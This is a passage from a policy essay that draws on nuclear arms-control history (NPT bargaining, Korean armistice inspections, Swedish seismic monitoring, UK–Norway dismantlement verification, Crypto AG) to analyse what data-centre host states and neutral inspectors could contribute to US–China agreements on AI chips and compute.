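**Peaceful uses.** Castañeda argued that countries which renounced certain experiments "for all time" should receive the benefits of those experiments as a right. His draft gave the more advanced countries a "duty to contribute" to nuclear industries elsewhere. The American mission had cabled this wording to the U.S. Department of State a day before his speech. The American delegation feared an open-ended obligation, and Fisher and Roshchin agreed that "duty" must be removed. In the final Article IV, members promise to "co-operate in contributing" if they are in a position to do so. They also undertake to "facilitate" the exchange of equipment, materials and information. Burr traces the word "facilitate" to a Nigerian proposal.

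It soon mattered that Article IV promised cooperation rather than making it a duty. Burr describes how Washington and its European allies restricted exports of sensitive technology, such as the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium, and tightened the restrictions after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Other countries could cite Article IV when they complained about the restrictions, but it did not guarantee them supply.

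**Peaceful explosions.** Castañeda accepted that peaceful explosive devices were "nothing other than nuclear bombs", so non-nuclear states could not be allowed to build them. In return, he wanted the nuclear powers to provide the explosions through an international body. The Americans wanted to keep the option of arranging them directly with each customer. Sweden tried and failed to remove the reference to direct deals, and the final Article V allows both methods. The non-nuclear states had put much of their bargaining effort into a benefit that engineers had forecast but that never became a practical service.

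**Regional zones.** Mexico asked for an article confirming that states could still create nuclear-weapon-free zones. The United States had seen no need for one in 1966, but a year later both powers accepted the Mexican text unchanged as Article VII. This was the easiest concession because the rest of the treaty did not restrict such zones.

### How Article VI lost its list

Mexico's fourth proposal, on disarmament, changed the most. Castañeda reasoned that the nuclear powers could not promise to reach agreements with one another but could promise to try. He admitted this would be an "imperfect obligation" because it carried no sanctions.

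Fisher and Roshchin first removed the list of measures, which Mexico had headed with a ban on all nuclear tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission both opposed such a ban. Roshchin then suggested a text that still required the nuclear powers to seek "further agreements" with "all speed and perseverance". The American counter-draft of 5 October dropped the reference to speed, extended the obligation to every member and specified that the agreements must be "verifiable". Roshchin strongly objected to that word. The Americans would not promise agreements without it, so the two sides replaced the reference to agreements on stopping the arms race with "effective measures". The non-aligned states lost part of their text because the superpowers disagreed about inspections.

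Sweden recovered a little in February 1968. According to the next part of the agency's declassified history (U.S. Department of State, 2018), officials in Washington praised the "moderation and reasonableness" of the Swedish amendments. One of them added "at an early date" to Article VI and changed "disarmament" to "nuclear disarmament".

| | Mexico's draft | Final Article VI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | Each nuclear-weapon state | Every member |
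| Aim of the talks | "Further agreements" | "Effective measures" |
| Measures named | End tests, end manufacture, destroy stockpiles, remove weapons and delivery vehicles from arsenals | None |
| Pace | "With all speed and perseverance" | "At an early date", for ending the arms race |
| General disarmament | Reach agreement on a treaty | Negotiate on a treaty |

Neither text set a deadline. Romania, a Soviet ally that often disagreed with Moscow, had proposed that the members meet to decide what to do if the nuclear powers had not adopted disarmament measures within five years. The co-chairmen rejected this. The General Assembly's resolution commending the treaty, printed in a United Nations report, stated that disarmament measures must follow "as soon as possible", but it was not binding.

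Even in its weaker form, the article was a concession. Three days before Castañeda's speech, Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, had asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk for stronger language on disarmament. Rusk resisted any "legal requirement" and offered to improve the preamble. Less than three weeks later, the United States sent its delegation a draft article. Japan's request had helped, and American officials had been looking for concessions since the spring, but the timing strongly suggests that Mexico's proposal changed the American position.

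It is much harder to show that Article VI reduced any arsenal. Burr notes that the American and Russian arsenals are about 85 per cent below their Cold War levels, but the two countries negotiated most of those cuts with each other, when both had other reasons to want smaller arsenals.

### Review, renewal and exit

Japan, which had no seat on the ENDC, wanted a review conference every five years so that other countries could check whether the nuclear powers were keeping their promises. Britain wanted the conferences to examine the purposes in the preamble as well as the articles. Foster supported both ideas and pointed out that the British amendment could substitute for a list of disarmament measures, which he and Roshchin opposed. Roshchin did not want a conference about general disarmament because, he said, the powers were unlikely to achieve it soon.

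In January 1968 Roshchin said he might accept further conferences if the nuclear powers could veto them. An American delegate, Samuel De Palma, replied that this would look like giving with one hand and taking away with the other. In March Moscow accepted the Swedish amendment, which let a majority of members call a conference every five years. The first NPT Review Conference met in Geneva and issued its *Final Document* (1975). Members have kept meeting since, though several conferences have ended without an agreed text.

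Italy objected to a treaty of unlimited duration because the non-nuclear states would be making a permanent sacrifice and the nuclear powers would not. In 1965 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed a moratorium under which non-nuclear states would forgo nuclear weapons for a fixed period and then be free to pursue them. The NPT's negotiators eventually agreed that a majority of members would decide after 25 years how much longer the treaty should last.

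That clause proved valuable in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely and, as part of the package, set 1996 as the target for finishing negotiations on a comprehensive test ban. The negotiators met the target. The non-nuclear states had finally obtained a date when their consent was about to expire, but by agreeing to an indefinite extension they gave up the chance to use that pressure again.

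A member can leave the NPT on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. American officials warned at the time that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb, as papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show.

### Who did badly and who did better

The eight non-aligned states disagreed about what the treaty should contain. Brazil insisted on the right to develop its own peaceful nuclear explosives, while Mexico was ready to give them up and Sweden wanted them under international supervision. Most of the eight wanted the treaty to include a promise that nuclear powers would not use their weapons against non-nuclear states, but Sweden thought this would cause too many difficulties for the United States. The treaty contains no such promise, and the nuclear powers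 instead offered a Security Council resolution on helping victims of nuclear attack.

The eight also had little control over the procedure. By November 1967 the co-chairmen had spent weeks privately reworking Mexico's text but had shown no one the result, because Moscow wanted to settle Article III first. At an informal meeting Romania's delegate complained that there had been no dialogue. The Swedes told the Americans privately that the non-aligned delegations felt a "deep and growing resentment". In a later debate recorded by the United Nations, a delegate said that the ENDC had worked quickly only when it was "disarming nations which were already disarmed".

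India wanted the nuclear powers to stop producing weapons and to accept the same inspections as everyone else. In April 1968 Foster told Yugoslavia's ambassador that the United States could not change the treaty to satisfy India or Brazil without making it ineffective. Both countries abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions. India has never signed, Burma, another of the eight, did not join until 1992, and Brazil did not join until 1998. Refusing to sign kept a country's options open, but it won no better terms once the superpowers had decided they could manage without that country's signature.

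American allies had more influence over the part of the treaty that affected their industries. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg belonged to Euratom, a European organisation with its own nuclear inspectors, and did not want the IAEA to replace those inspectors. The United States redrafted Article III around their principles, and the Soviet Union accepted the result. The United States and Britain also offered to admit IAEA inspectors to their own civilian plants, to address the complaint that inspections would burden only the non-nuclear states. These allies had influence because their nuclear industries were advanced and Moscow particularly wanted West Germany to join.

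### Which AI agreements would need other states

A country has this kind of bargaining power only if the agreement would work much worse without that country. The United States and China can exchange incident warnings or declare a shared norm by themselves. Limits on the spread of AI depend more on other countries, because companies design, make, install and rent out AI chips in several countries.

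| What other states control | Main places | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and materials for making chips | Netherlands, Japan, Germany | US allies |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | South Korea is a US ally, and Taiwan depends on American support |
| Data centres in South-East Asia | Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand | Non-Aligned Movement members, though Thailand is also a US treaty ally |
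| Data centres in the Gulf | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Non-Aligned Movement members with close American military ties |
| Data centres in Latin America | Brazil | Outside both camps, but not a full member of the Movement |

American allies hold the strongest positions in this table. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and chemicals. In 2023, after American lobbying, both governments tightened controls on exports that could help China make such chips. A US–China agreement on chip production would need their cooperation whether it tightened or loosened those controls. They could bargain hard, as the Euratom countries did, but Beijing would see them as part of the American side.

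The neutral and non-aligned states mostly have data centres, which are easier to replace than ASML's machines. A company that loses access in Malaysia can look for space in Indonesia or the Gulf. Each host therefore has limited power alone, but together they could leave a large gap in any agreement about who may use advanced chips.

Access to models gives other states less to trade. American and Chinese developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, and the countries that host data centres have no say. A host matters more when a developer keeps the weights private but runs a copy in a local data centre to serve nearby customers. The host's laws and security then help determine whether someone can steal the weights.

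### The remote-access rule

An American rule of November 2026 shows how much the United States can do without anyone else's consent. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting round export restrictions through data centres "in third countries". Earlier guidance from BIS (2026) already required licences for chips meant for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, and the new rule extends this approach to renting.

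Morrison Foerster's legal analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is based in one of those countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure of chip speed. By a rough calculation, 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach that level. The threshold is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips or more that developers use to train frontier models.

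The rule adds linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting customers among them. It also covers a data centre that changes its customers after buying the chips. Operators already selling this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, out of concern that buyers there might divert them. It exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, provided they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore import chips without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. The Euratom countries complained of similar unequal treatment over inspections in 1967.

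Foster could not have used a licence to stop India building a bomb from its own materials. The United States can restrict data centres in Malaysia because they depend on chips that remain subject to American law wherever they go. This dependence considerably weakens the host countries' bargaining position, since Washington did not need their signatures to issue the rule and can tighten it without asking them.

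Washington still needs host governments' help to enforce the licence requirement. The requirement depends on what the seller knows, and a Chinese customer may hide behind a local company. The host government can examine company registers, follow shipments through customs and let inspectors into a building. Washington also says it wants the world to adopt American AI technology, and a host that finds the terms intolerable could buy Chinese chips instead. Both give the host leverage, though less of it as long as American chips are better.

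The rule may also become a subject for the US–China talks. BIS acknowledged that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with Beijing, so his department could offer to relax the rule in return for a Chinese concession. Malaysia and Singapore would then find Washington and Beijing deciding who may rent space in their data centres, much as the eight found Articles I and II already settled.

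### What the host states could ask for

Host states could offer to keep records, for both the United States and China, of who is using large amounts of compute on their territory, and to carry out inspections when the records look wrong. The United States would learn whether Chinese companies were evading its rules. China might accept such checks if they left its companies a clear right to rent computing power below an agreed level. In return, the hosts could ask for four concessions.

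A promise to "facilitate" access to chips would repeat the weakness of the treaty's Article IV, which set no quantities or deadlines. The hosts should ask for both. For example, a data centre that passed an agreed audit could receive its chip licence within sixty days, and any refusal would require written reasons. The hosts should also concentrate on chips and models that already exist, because the future benefits of superintelligence might never materialise, like the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions that the treaty promised to share in Article V.

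American companies operating in a host country could face the same audits as local ones. The United States and Britain set a useful precedent when they offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspection. The offer addressed resentment over unequal treatment, and neither country had to give up any weapons.

The hosts could insist that a majority of members be able to call a review conference, and that the United States and China report to it on their own restraint. Five years between conferences would be far too long for AI, and one year might be too short to gather evidence, so two seems reasonable.

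**Renewal and exit.** The hosts' consent could expire after three years unless they renewed it, as Fanfani suggested for nuclear weapons. Each renewal would then give them the kind of leverage that non-nuclear states had in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension. But the United States would worry about a version of "nuclear pregnancy", in which a country imported thousands of chips as a member, then left the agreement and rented them to anyone. It would probably demand that the agreement's limits continue to apply to those chips.

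The hosts would have to make these demands together, which may be the hardest part. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and the Gulf states compete for the same investment, and Washington can offer any of them an easier licence for abandoning the joint demands. The ENDC's eight non-aligned members were not competing for customers and still could not agree on a draft treaty. Mexico got further by writing a modest text on its own and letting others support it. A single respected host, perhaps Singapore, could try the same.

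### Why a limit on development would give them less

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the compute their companies could use to train a single model. Few other countries have developers near the frontier, so their refusal to sign would not immediately undermine the cap. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position when they limited their strategic missiles in 1972. They did not need Mexico's consent, so Mexico could not demand concessions in return for it.

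Overseas data centres would give third countries some influence, because an American or Chinese company might try to train a forbidden model there. But each government could apply the limit to its own companies wherever they operated. The remote-access rule already depends on where a data centre's customers are headquartered rather than where the data centre is. The host countries could usefully help to detect cheating, but they would be helping to enforce an agreement that others had made.

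Their position would improve if the ceiling were low or stayed in place for many years. Better chips and training methods would gradually make forbidden models affordable to companies in Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf. Washington and Beijing would then have to ask those countries not to build systems that they themselves had already built or had agreed to forgo. As in 1967, they would need other countries' signatures, and the countries whose consent mattered most would again mostly be American allies.

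## Neutral states as inspectors: the record since 1953

States that host data centres could offer to inspect them for both the United States and China, but outsiders have seldom done such work in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how the parties checked compliance, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight at all. Under others, members could only raise concerns with one another, or they reported on themselves and nobody checked the reports. The strictest category, in which an independent body had a right of access, gained 17 new agreements in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

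The researchers did this work in a two-day workshop and used "independent" loosely. Their examples include the American–Soviet arms talks of the 1970s, which relied on each side's own satellites, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. Neither involved a third party, so neutral inspectors must be even rarer than the figures indicate.

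Wan and colleagues conclude that inspection lasts when rivals have much to lose from secret cheating and no other way to detect it. Korea in 1953 nearly met both conditions, yet inspections there ended within three years.

### Korea: inspectors with nothing to see

The armistice of July 1953 was meant to freeze the opposing forces in Korea at their existing strength. Each side could rotate up to 35,000 troops a month and replace worn-out weapons, but only one for one. The incoming troops and weapons had to pass through ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission would station teams at these ports and could send mobile teams to investigate alleged violations elsewhere.

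*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how each side named two of the commission's four members. The American-led United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Under the armistice, a country counted as neutral if its troops had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies. Every team had equal numbers of officers from the two pairs, and nobody had a tie-breaking vote.

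In the North, the teams had to announce inspections two hours ahead and could not see original shipping documents. At one railway station they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched what North Korea had declared. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, inspected another station in November 1953 with a party of about thirty and found many boxes of apples. He thought effective control would require at least a hundred inspection sites.

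That October the UN Command asked for an investigation of Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea had received fighter aircraft smuggled in after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. When a team finally arrived, it found no shipping containers. The Swiss member asked for the flight log, which might have shown whether the aircraft on the base had been there during the war, but the base commander refused to provide it. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the aircraft had been there all along. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign, so the commission reported nothing. A Swedish delegate later asked whether teams should visit the North only when North Korea admitted a violation.

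North Korea's own nominees knew about the obstruction. Internal Czechoslovak reports mention false information and insufficient help from the North Koreans, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*. On the other side, Grafström found the UN Command very careless with its reports on weapons shipments, and from April 1954 the Command imposed restrictions in the South much like those in the North.

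By January 1955 the head of the UN Command wanted to abolish the commission and drop the limits on troops and weapons. The Americans argued that North Korea was rearming out of sight while Polish and Czechoslovak officers watched the southern ports, and they suspected those officers of spying. In the armistice's last year of inspections the UN Command filed 1,969 reports on weapons shipments and the other side filed 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. Sweden and Switzerland also thought the inspections pointless, but they refused to withdraw on American terms because that would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union.

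On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it would "provisionally suspend" the commission's work in the South while the other side remained in default. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956) includes the notice and an allied note blaming China and North Korea for "systematic frustration" of the inspectors. The teams left the ports on both sides within two weeks. A year later the UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, which had been an obstacle to American plans to bring nuclear warheads to South Korea.

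A fifth member could have broken the ties, as India did on a separate commission for prisoners of war, but it could not have made a base commander hand over his log. The armistice also set no penalty for obstructing an inspection. When the North obstructed inspections, the UN Command chose its own penalty and ended them altogether. It called this a "remedial step" in a report to the UN, which the U.S. State Department summarises. Mexico's 1962 proposal would have allowed a smaller response, because a refused inspection would have released the other side from one specific promise.

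The commission still exists. Dodis (2023), a Swiss research centre for diplomatic documents, confirms that all the commission's control work stopped in 1956, but Swiss and Swedish officers remain at Panmunjom, on the border. Jonsson argues that their presence has helped to keep the peace. That may be true, but it is not the job the commission was given in the armistice.

### Sweden and the seismologists

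Sweden had more success monitoring with instruments than with officers at railway stations. The international scientific commission that the ENDC's non-aligned members suggested in 1962 had come to nothing. On 26 March 1976 Sweden submitted two papers to the Geneva disarmament conference, one of them on international measures to monitor a complete ban. Console recounts in *The GSE Story* that the conference set up an Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July.

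The Group's job was to work out how countries could exchange and analyse earthquake data. It did not negotiate a test ban, so governments that opposed one could still send their seismologists. Ola Dahlman of the Swedish defence research institute chaired it from 1982 to 1996, according to the Asan Institute. Its members came from both blocs and from outside them, and they adopted their third report unanimously in 1984, when Cold War tensions were high (Conference on Disarmament (1984)).

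The Group ran three large trials, and each asked more of the participants:

- **1984.** Countries sent short summaries of the tremors they had recorded, such as arrival times and strengths, over the network that weather services used.
- **1991.** They also exchanged the recordings themselves, so a scientist in another country could re-examine a doubtful event without relying on someone else's summary.
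- **From 1995.** Stations sent data rapidly to one international centre near Washington, which analysed them and returned the results to everyone.

The third trial entered full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so they could base the treaty's seismic network on a system that was already running. NORSAR (1996), a Norwegian seismological institute, judged seismic monitoring the best developed of the four technologies planned for the treaty, and gave much of the credit to the Group. The other three detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. By 2025 the whole system had about 300 stations around the world (NORSAR, 2025).

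The system also avoids the commission's problem in Korea, where four members had to agree on a verdict before they could report anything. The centre, now in Vienna, sends its data and analysis to all the treaty's member states. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test, and one that distrusts the centre's analysis can check the recordings.

Sweden deserves much of the credit for starting the Group and leading it for so long, but NATO countries helped substantially. The United States ran the data centre for the third trial. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian, was the Group's scientific secretary for all twenty years of its existence, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. The Group had worked for almost eighteen years before the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the treaty, and the end of the Cold War did much more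 than seismology to bring about those negotiations. Without the Group there would probably still have been a treaty, but the negotiators would have had to design a network from scratch or accept one side's design.

### The six-nation offer

In 1986 Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to put their own people on Soviet and American soil, an arrangement closer to the Korean model. The six governments had campaigned together against the arms race since 1984. Greece, a NATO member, was neither neutral nor non-aligned.

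After the Soviet Union stopped testing on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, the six urged both powers to halt tests for a year. They initially planned to monitor the halt from their own territories. In a joint message, Alfonsín, de la Madrid and colleagues argued that third-party verification would give "a high degree of certainty".

Mikhail Gorbachev's reply of 6 November was friendly but guarded (United Nations' *Letter dated 12 November 1985 from the Permanent Representative*, 1985). He thought the two powers' own instruments could show whether anyone was testing, but said that if they agreed on a total ban, it would be possible to find other methods, including those the six had mentioned. In December he went further, suggesting that President Reagan accept the six's offer, with American visits to Soviet test sites if anything remained unclear (Los Angeles Times'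 *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*).

The White House welcomed the idea of visits but refused the moratorium. In a statement of 19 December, it called verification an issue "quite separate" from a halt (Reagan Library (1985)). It argued that the United States needed to test to keep its weapons reliable, and that the Soviet Union had broken an earlier moratorium in 1961 with some forty explosions in a few weeks. In March 1986 Reagan instead proposed talks between American and Soviet experts, and invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to see a new way of measuring an explosion's size (Reagan Library (1986)). Such measurements would help to enforce a limit on the size of tests, but had little to do with checking that no tests took place.

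The six nevertheless worked out their offer in detail at a summit in Ixtapa, Mexico, on 7 August 1986. The full text is in the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 14 de agosto de 1986 dirigida al Secretario General* (1986).

| What the six would do | Where | Did it need the superpowers' permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Help to run five to eight temporary seismic stations around each test site for a year | Nevada, Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya | Yes |
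| Post observers at 20 to 30 existing stations in each country, to check that staff ran them properly and reported all the data | Across the United States and the Soviet Union | Yes |
| Join inspections of unclear tremors and large chemical explosions | Wherever they occurred | Yes |
| Exchange data on suspected tests and publish yearly figures | Their own countries | No |

The plan was technically sound. Stations that close to a test site could have detected explosions of a small fraction of a kiloton. The observers would also have addressed a concern negotiators had had since the 1950s, that a country might doctor the readings from its own stations. The six asked to meet American and Soviet experts to discuss the details, leaving the date and place open (Alfonsín, Papandreu and colleagues (1986), in *Mensaje de los Jefes de Estado y de Gobierno*).

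Eleven days later Gorbachev extended his moratorium to the end of the year. American government analysts at FBIS (1986) noted that he cited the six's appeals in support of the decision. The State Department restated existing policy (Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986)). The United States kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987, so the six never had a joint halt to monitor.

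The United States turned the offer down because it wanted to go on testing, not because it distrusted Swedish or Mexican seismologists. *The Politics of Verification*, an article on the test limits of the period, argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations were trying to avoid tighter restrictions. Better monitoring could not change that aim. Gorbachev also risked little by supporting the offer, since he could expect Washington to refuse the ban on which it depended.

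But Moscow had already let American scientists in, so it was not simply posturing. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. The Soviet leadership endorsed the project on 9 July, in the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). The first station opened in Kazakhstan the same day, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, says the Americans raised about $1 million for it in three weeks.

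When Soviet tests resumed, an officer flew to each station beforehand to switch off and seal the instruments. Because of delays in getting staff back, the stations lost about half their recording time. But the procedure also gave the Americans advance notice of tests, which the Soviet Union had never announced before. The American government was less accommodating. It limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days and would not let them see the Nevada station sites unless they first attended an American test and a demonstration of its measuring method. Cochran, who negotiated the project, was plainly angry about this and is not an impartial witness.

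The project suggests that the superpowers did not need even the monitoring that the six had offered. A private American group had put instruments in Kazakhstan a month before the Ixtapa summit. In 1988 each government measured one test on the other's territory, without a third party.

### Britain, Norway and the sealed box

Seismologists can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but inspectors have to enter the plant to confirm that a country has dismantled a warhead, and there they might learn how to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so it could not simply show their inspectors how it takes a warhead apart.

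Britain offered in 2005 to work with other countries on verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. It made contact with Norway in 2006, and joint research began the following year, according to *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012). Norway has no nuclear weapons, but it is a NATO member and so not neutral. The work could therefore show whether a country without nuclear weapons can inspect a warhead safely, but not whether a rival would let it.

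The partners studied two techniques. Under "managed access", the host and the inspectors agree in advance where the inspectors may go and what they may see, and the host covers up the rest. An "information barrier" is a sealed device attached to a radiation detector. The detector's full reading could reveal a warhead's design, so the device compares the reading with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail.

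Britain and Norway rehearsed the inspection of a warhead's dismantlement in Norway, using an imaginary warhead and reversing their roles. Norwegians played the nuclear power and British experts played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, so each side had to consider the other's concerns. The teams negotiated the rules and toured the mock plant in December 2008. In June 2009 the British team monitored the mock dismantlement and used two jointly designed information barriers, in the first field test of the equipment (UK-Norway Initiative (2010)).

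Both sides may distrust a device that shows only a green light. The host may fear that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in it, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green whatever is in the container. Building it together helps because each side knows the design, but each must still check that nobody has altered the device in use. The partners later made confidence in the verification process a separate research subject, alongside the two techniques, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

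Sweden and the United States later joined Britain and Norway in a partnership. A larger international group, including countries with and without nuclear weapons, worked through a dismantlement on paper and concluded that multinational monitoring should be possible, though "tough challenges remain" (IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*). No treaty yet uses any of these methods. Governments can also support such research partly to look committed to disarmament. FIIA's *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019) examines the British programme as both "substance and performance".

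### Crypto AG and the trouble with neutral equipment

Buying the sealed box from a neutral country may not make it trustworthy. More than a hundred governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug, and Swissinfo reports that American and West German intelligence could read what the machines encrypted.

The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, investigated the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). American intelligence first used the company through an arrangement with its Swedish owner, then bought it jointly with the West German service in 1970. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993. Crypto AG exported machines with encryption weak enough for its owners to break, and it benefited from Switzerland's reputation as a neutral state.

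From autumn 1993, Swiss intelligence learned who owned the company and began collecting what it needed to break the weak machines itself. It later gained access to this knowledge with American consent. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's activities, although the intelligence service had kept this from successive defence ministers. A neutral government can therefore offer its equipment sincerely without knowing what is inside it. The committee also found that Swiss law still allows a foreign service to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries if it does so jointly with Swiss intelligence.

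The committee believes that Switzerland never received weak machines. It attributes this partly to the company developing and making them in Switzerland, which allowed the Swiss authorities to check the machines they bought and even influence their design. Foreign customers did not have the same chance to inspect theirs, so Swiss origin was very little guarantee to them.

The same caution applies to any instrument for checking AI chips or data centres. The United States and China would each want to examine its design, choose some units at random to take apart, and test the rest against known samples. If they can do this, it matters much less which country made the instrument. A neutral state could still run the workshop where both sides check it.

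### Consent and evidence

The test-ban network's stations still send data, even though the Group of Scientific Experts finished its work in 1996, Sweden gave up neutrality in 2024, and the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. They recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea has never signed the treaty. The treaty also allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event, but only once it is in force.

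Part of the explanation is that the waves from an underground explosion cross borders, and stations in many countries record them. If one government switches off a station, other stations can still pick up the signal, though perhaps less clearly. In Korea, the inspectors had no backup way to detect a train that crossed the border at an unlisted point, so they lost all the evidence when North Korea kept them away.

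The network needs governments to pay for its stations and allow them on their land, but it does not need a government's consent at the time that government is cheating. Inspectors at a port, an airfield or a warhead plant do need that consent, whichever country they come from. The UK–Norway techniques might make a government more willing to admit inspectors by reducing what it would reveal, but it could still change its mind.

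Sweden could also do much of its work without an invitation. It needed trained seismologists, a defence institute willing to pay them and a conference that other countries' experts would attend. The six governments could also have exchanged data and published yearly figures without an invitation, the one part of their offer that Washington could not block. A neutral state that wants to inspect AI could likewise start developing methods and testing them publicly before either power has agreed to let it in. Sweden had almost twenty years to do this before the negotiators wanted the results, and nobody expects to have that long with AI.

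## What a neutral inspector of frontier AI would have to do

Seismic recordings reveal little about a country beyond ground movement, so Sweden's seismologists could exchange them without giving away many secrets. An inspector in a data centre, however, might learn how a company trains its models or find a way to steal one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to limiting weapons of any kind is that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help a rival.

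### The trade-off between inspection and secrecy

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, an agreement has two requirements. Inspection must be likely enough to catch cheating that it deters the rival from trying. It must also not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. Closer inspection catches more cheating but reveals more secrets, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. In their model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

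Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors needed to enter palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam therefore had a strong reason to keep inspectors out even when he had no weapons to hide, and American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had them.

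Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They never agreed to limit armies and air forces. Those limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down.

The trade-off is worse when forbidden activity looks like permitted work and when the building holds other secrets. Both are true of a frontier data centre, where the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and where the weights of the developer's best model may be stored. A commentary in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's warning to AI and adds that rivals may have less reason for restraint if the race could end in a lasting monopoly.

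### An inspector who answers only yes or no

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off if it received full access and reported only whether the state was complying. In an invented example, A is watching B, which has promised not to carry out a very large training run. Compared with having no agreement, each side gains 20 points if both keep it, while B would gain 60 by cheating undetected but lose 20 if A found out and retaliated. B therefore does better on average by cheating unless A has at least a 50 per cent chance of finding out.

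A's inspectors also learn things that A could use against B. Suppose A could gain 60 points by breaking the agreement and exploiting B's secrets if its inspections were thorough enough to catch all cheating, and proportionally less if they were weaker. Once A's chance of catching B rises above 33 per cent, A gains more than 20 points from breaking the agreement and will do so.

| Arrangement | Chance that A learns of cheating | A's gain from exploiting B's secrets | Result |
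|---|---|---|---|
| A inspects lightly | 30% | 18 | B cheats |
| A inspects closely | 60% | 36 | A breaks the agreement |
| A third party inspects very closely and reports yes or no | 90% | 0 | Both keep the agreement |
| The third party hides half the cheating it finds | 45% | 0 | B cheats |
| The third party leaks everything to A | 90% | 54 | A breaks the agreement |

A cannot inspect B directly, because its detection rate would have to be both above 50 per cent and below 33 per cent. The third party makes the agreement possible only if it is honest with A and keeps B's secrets.

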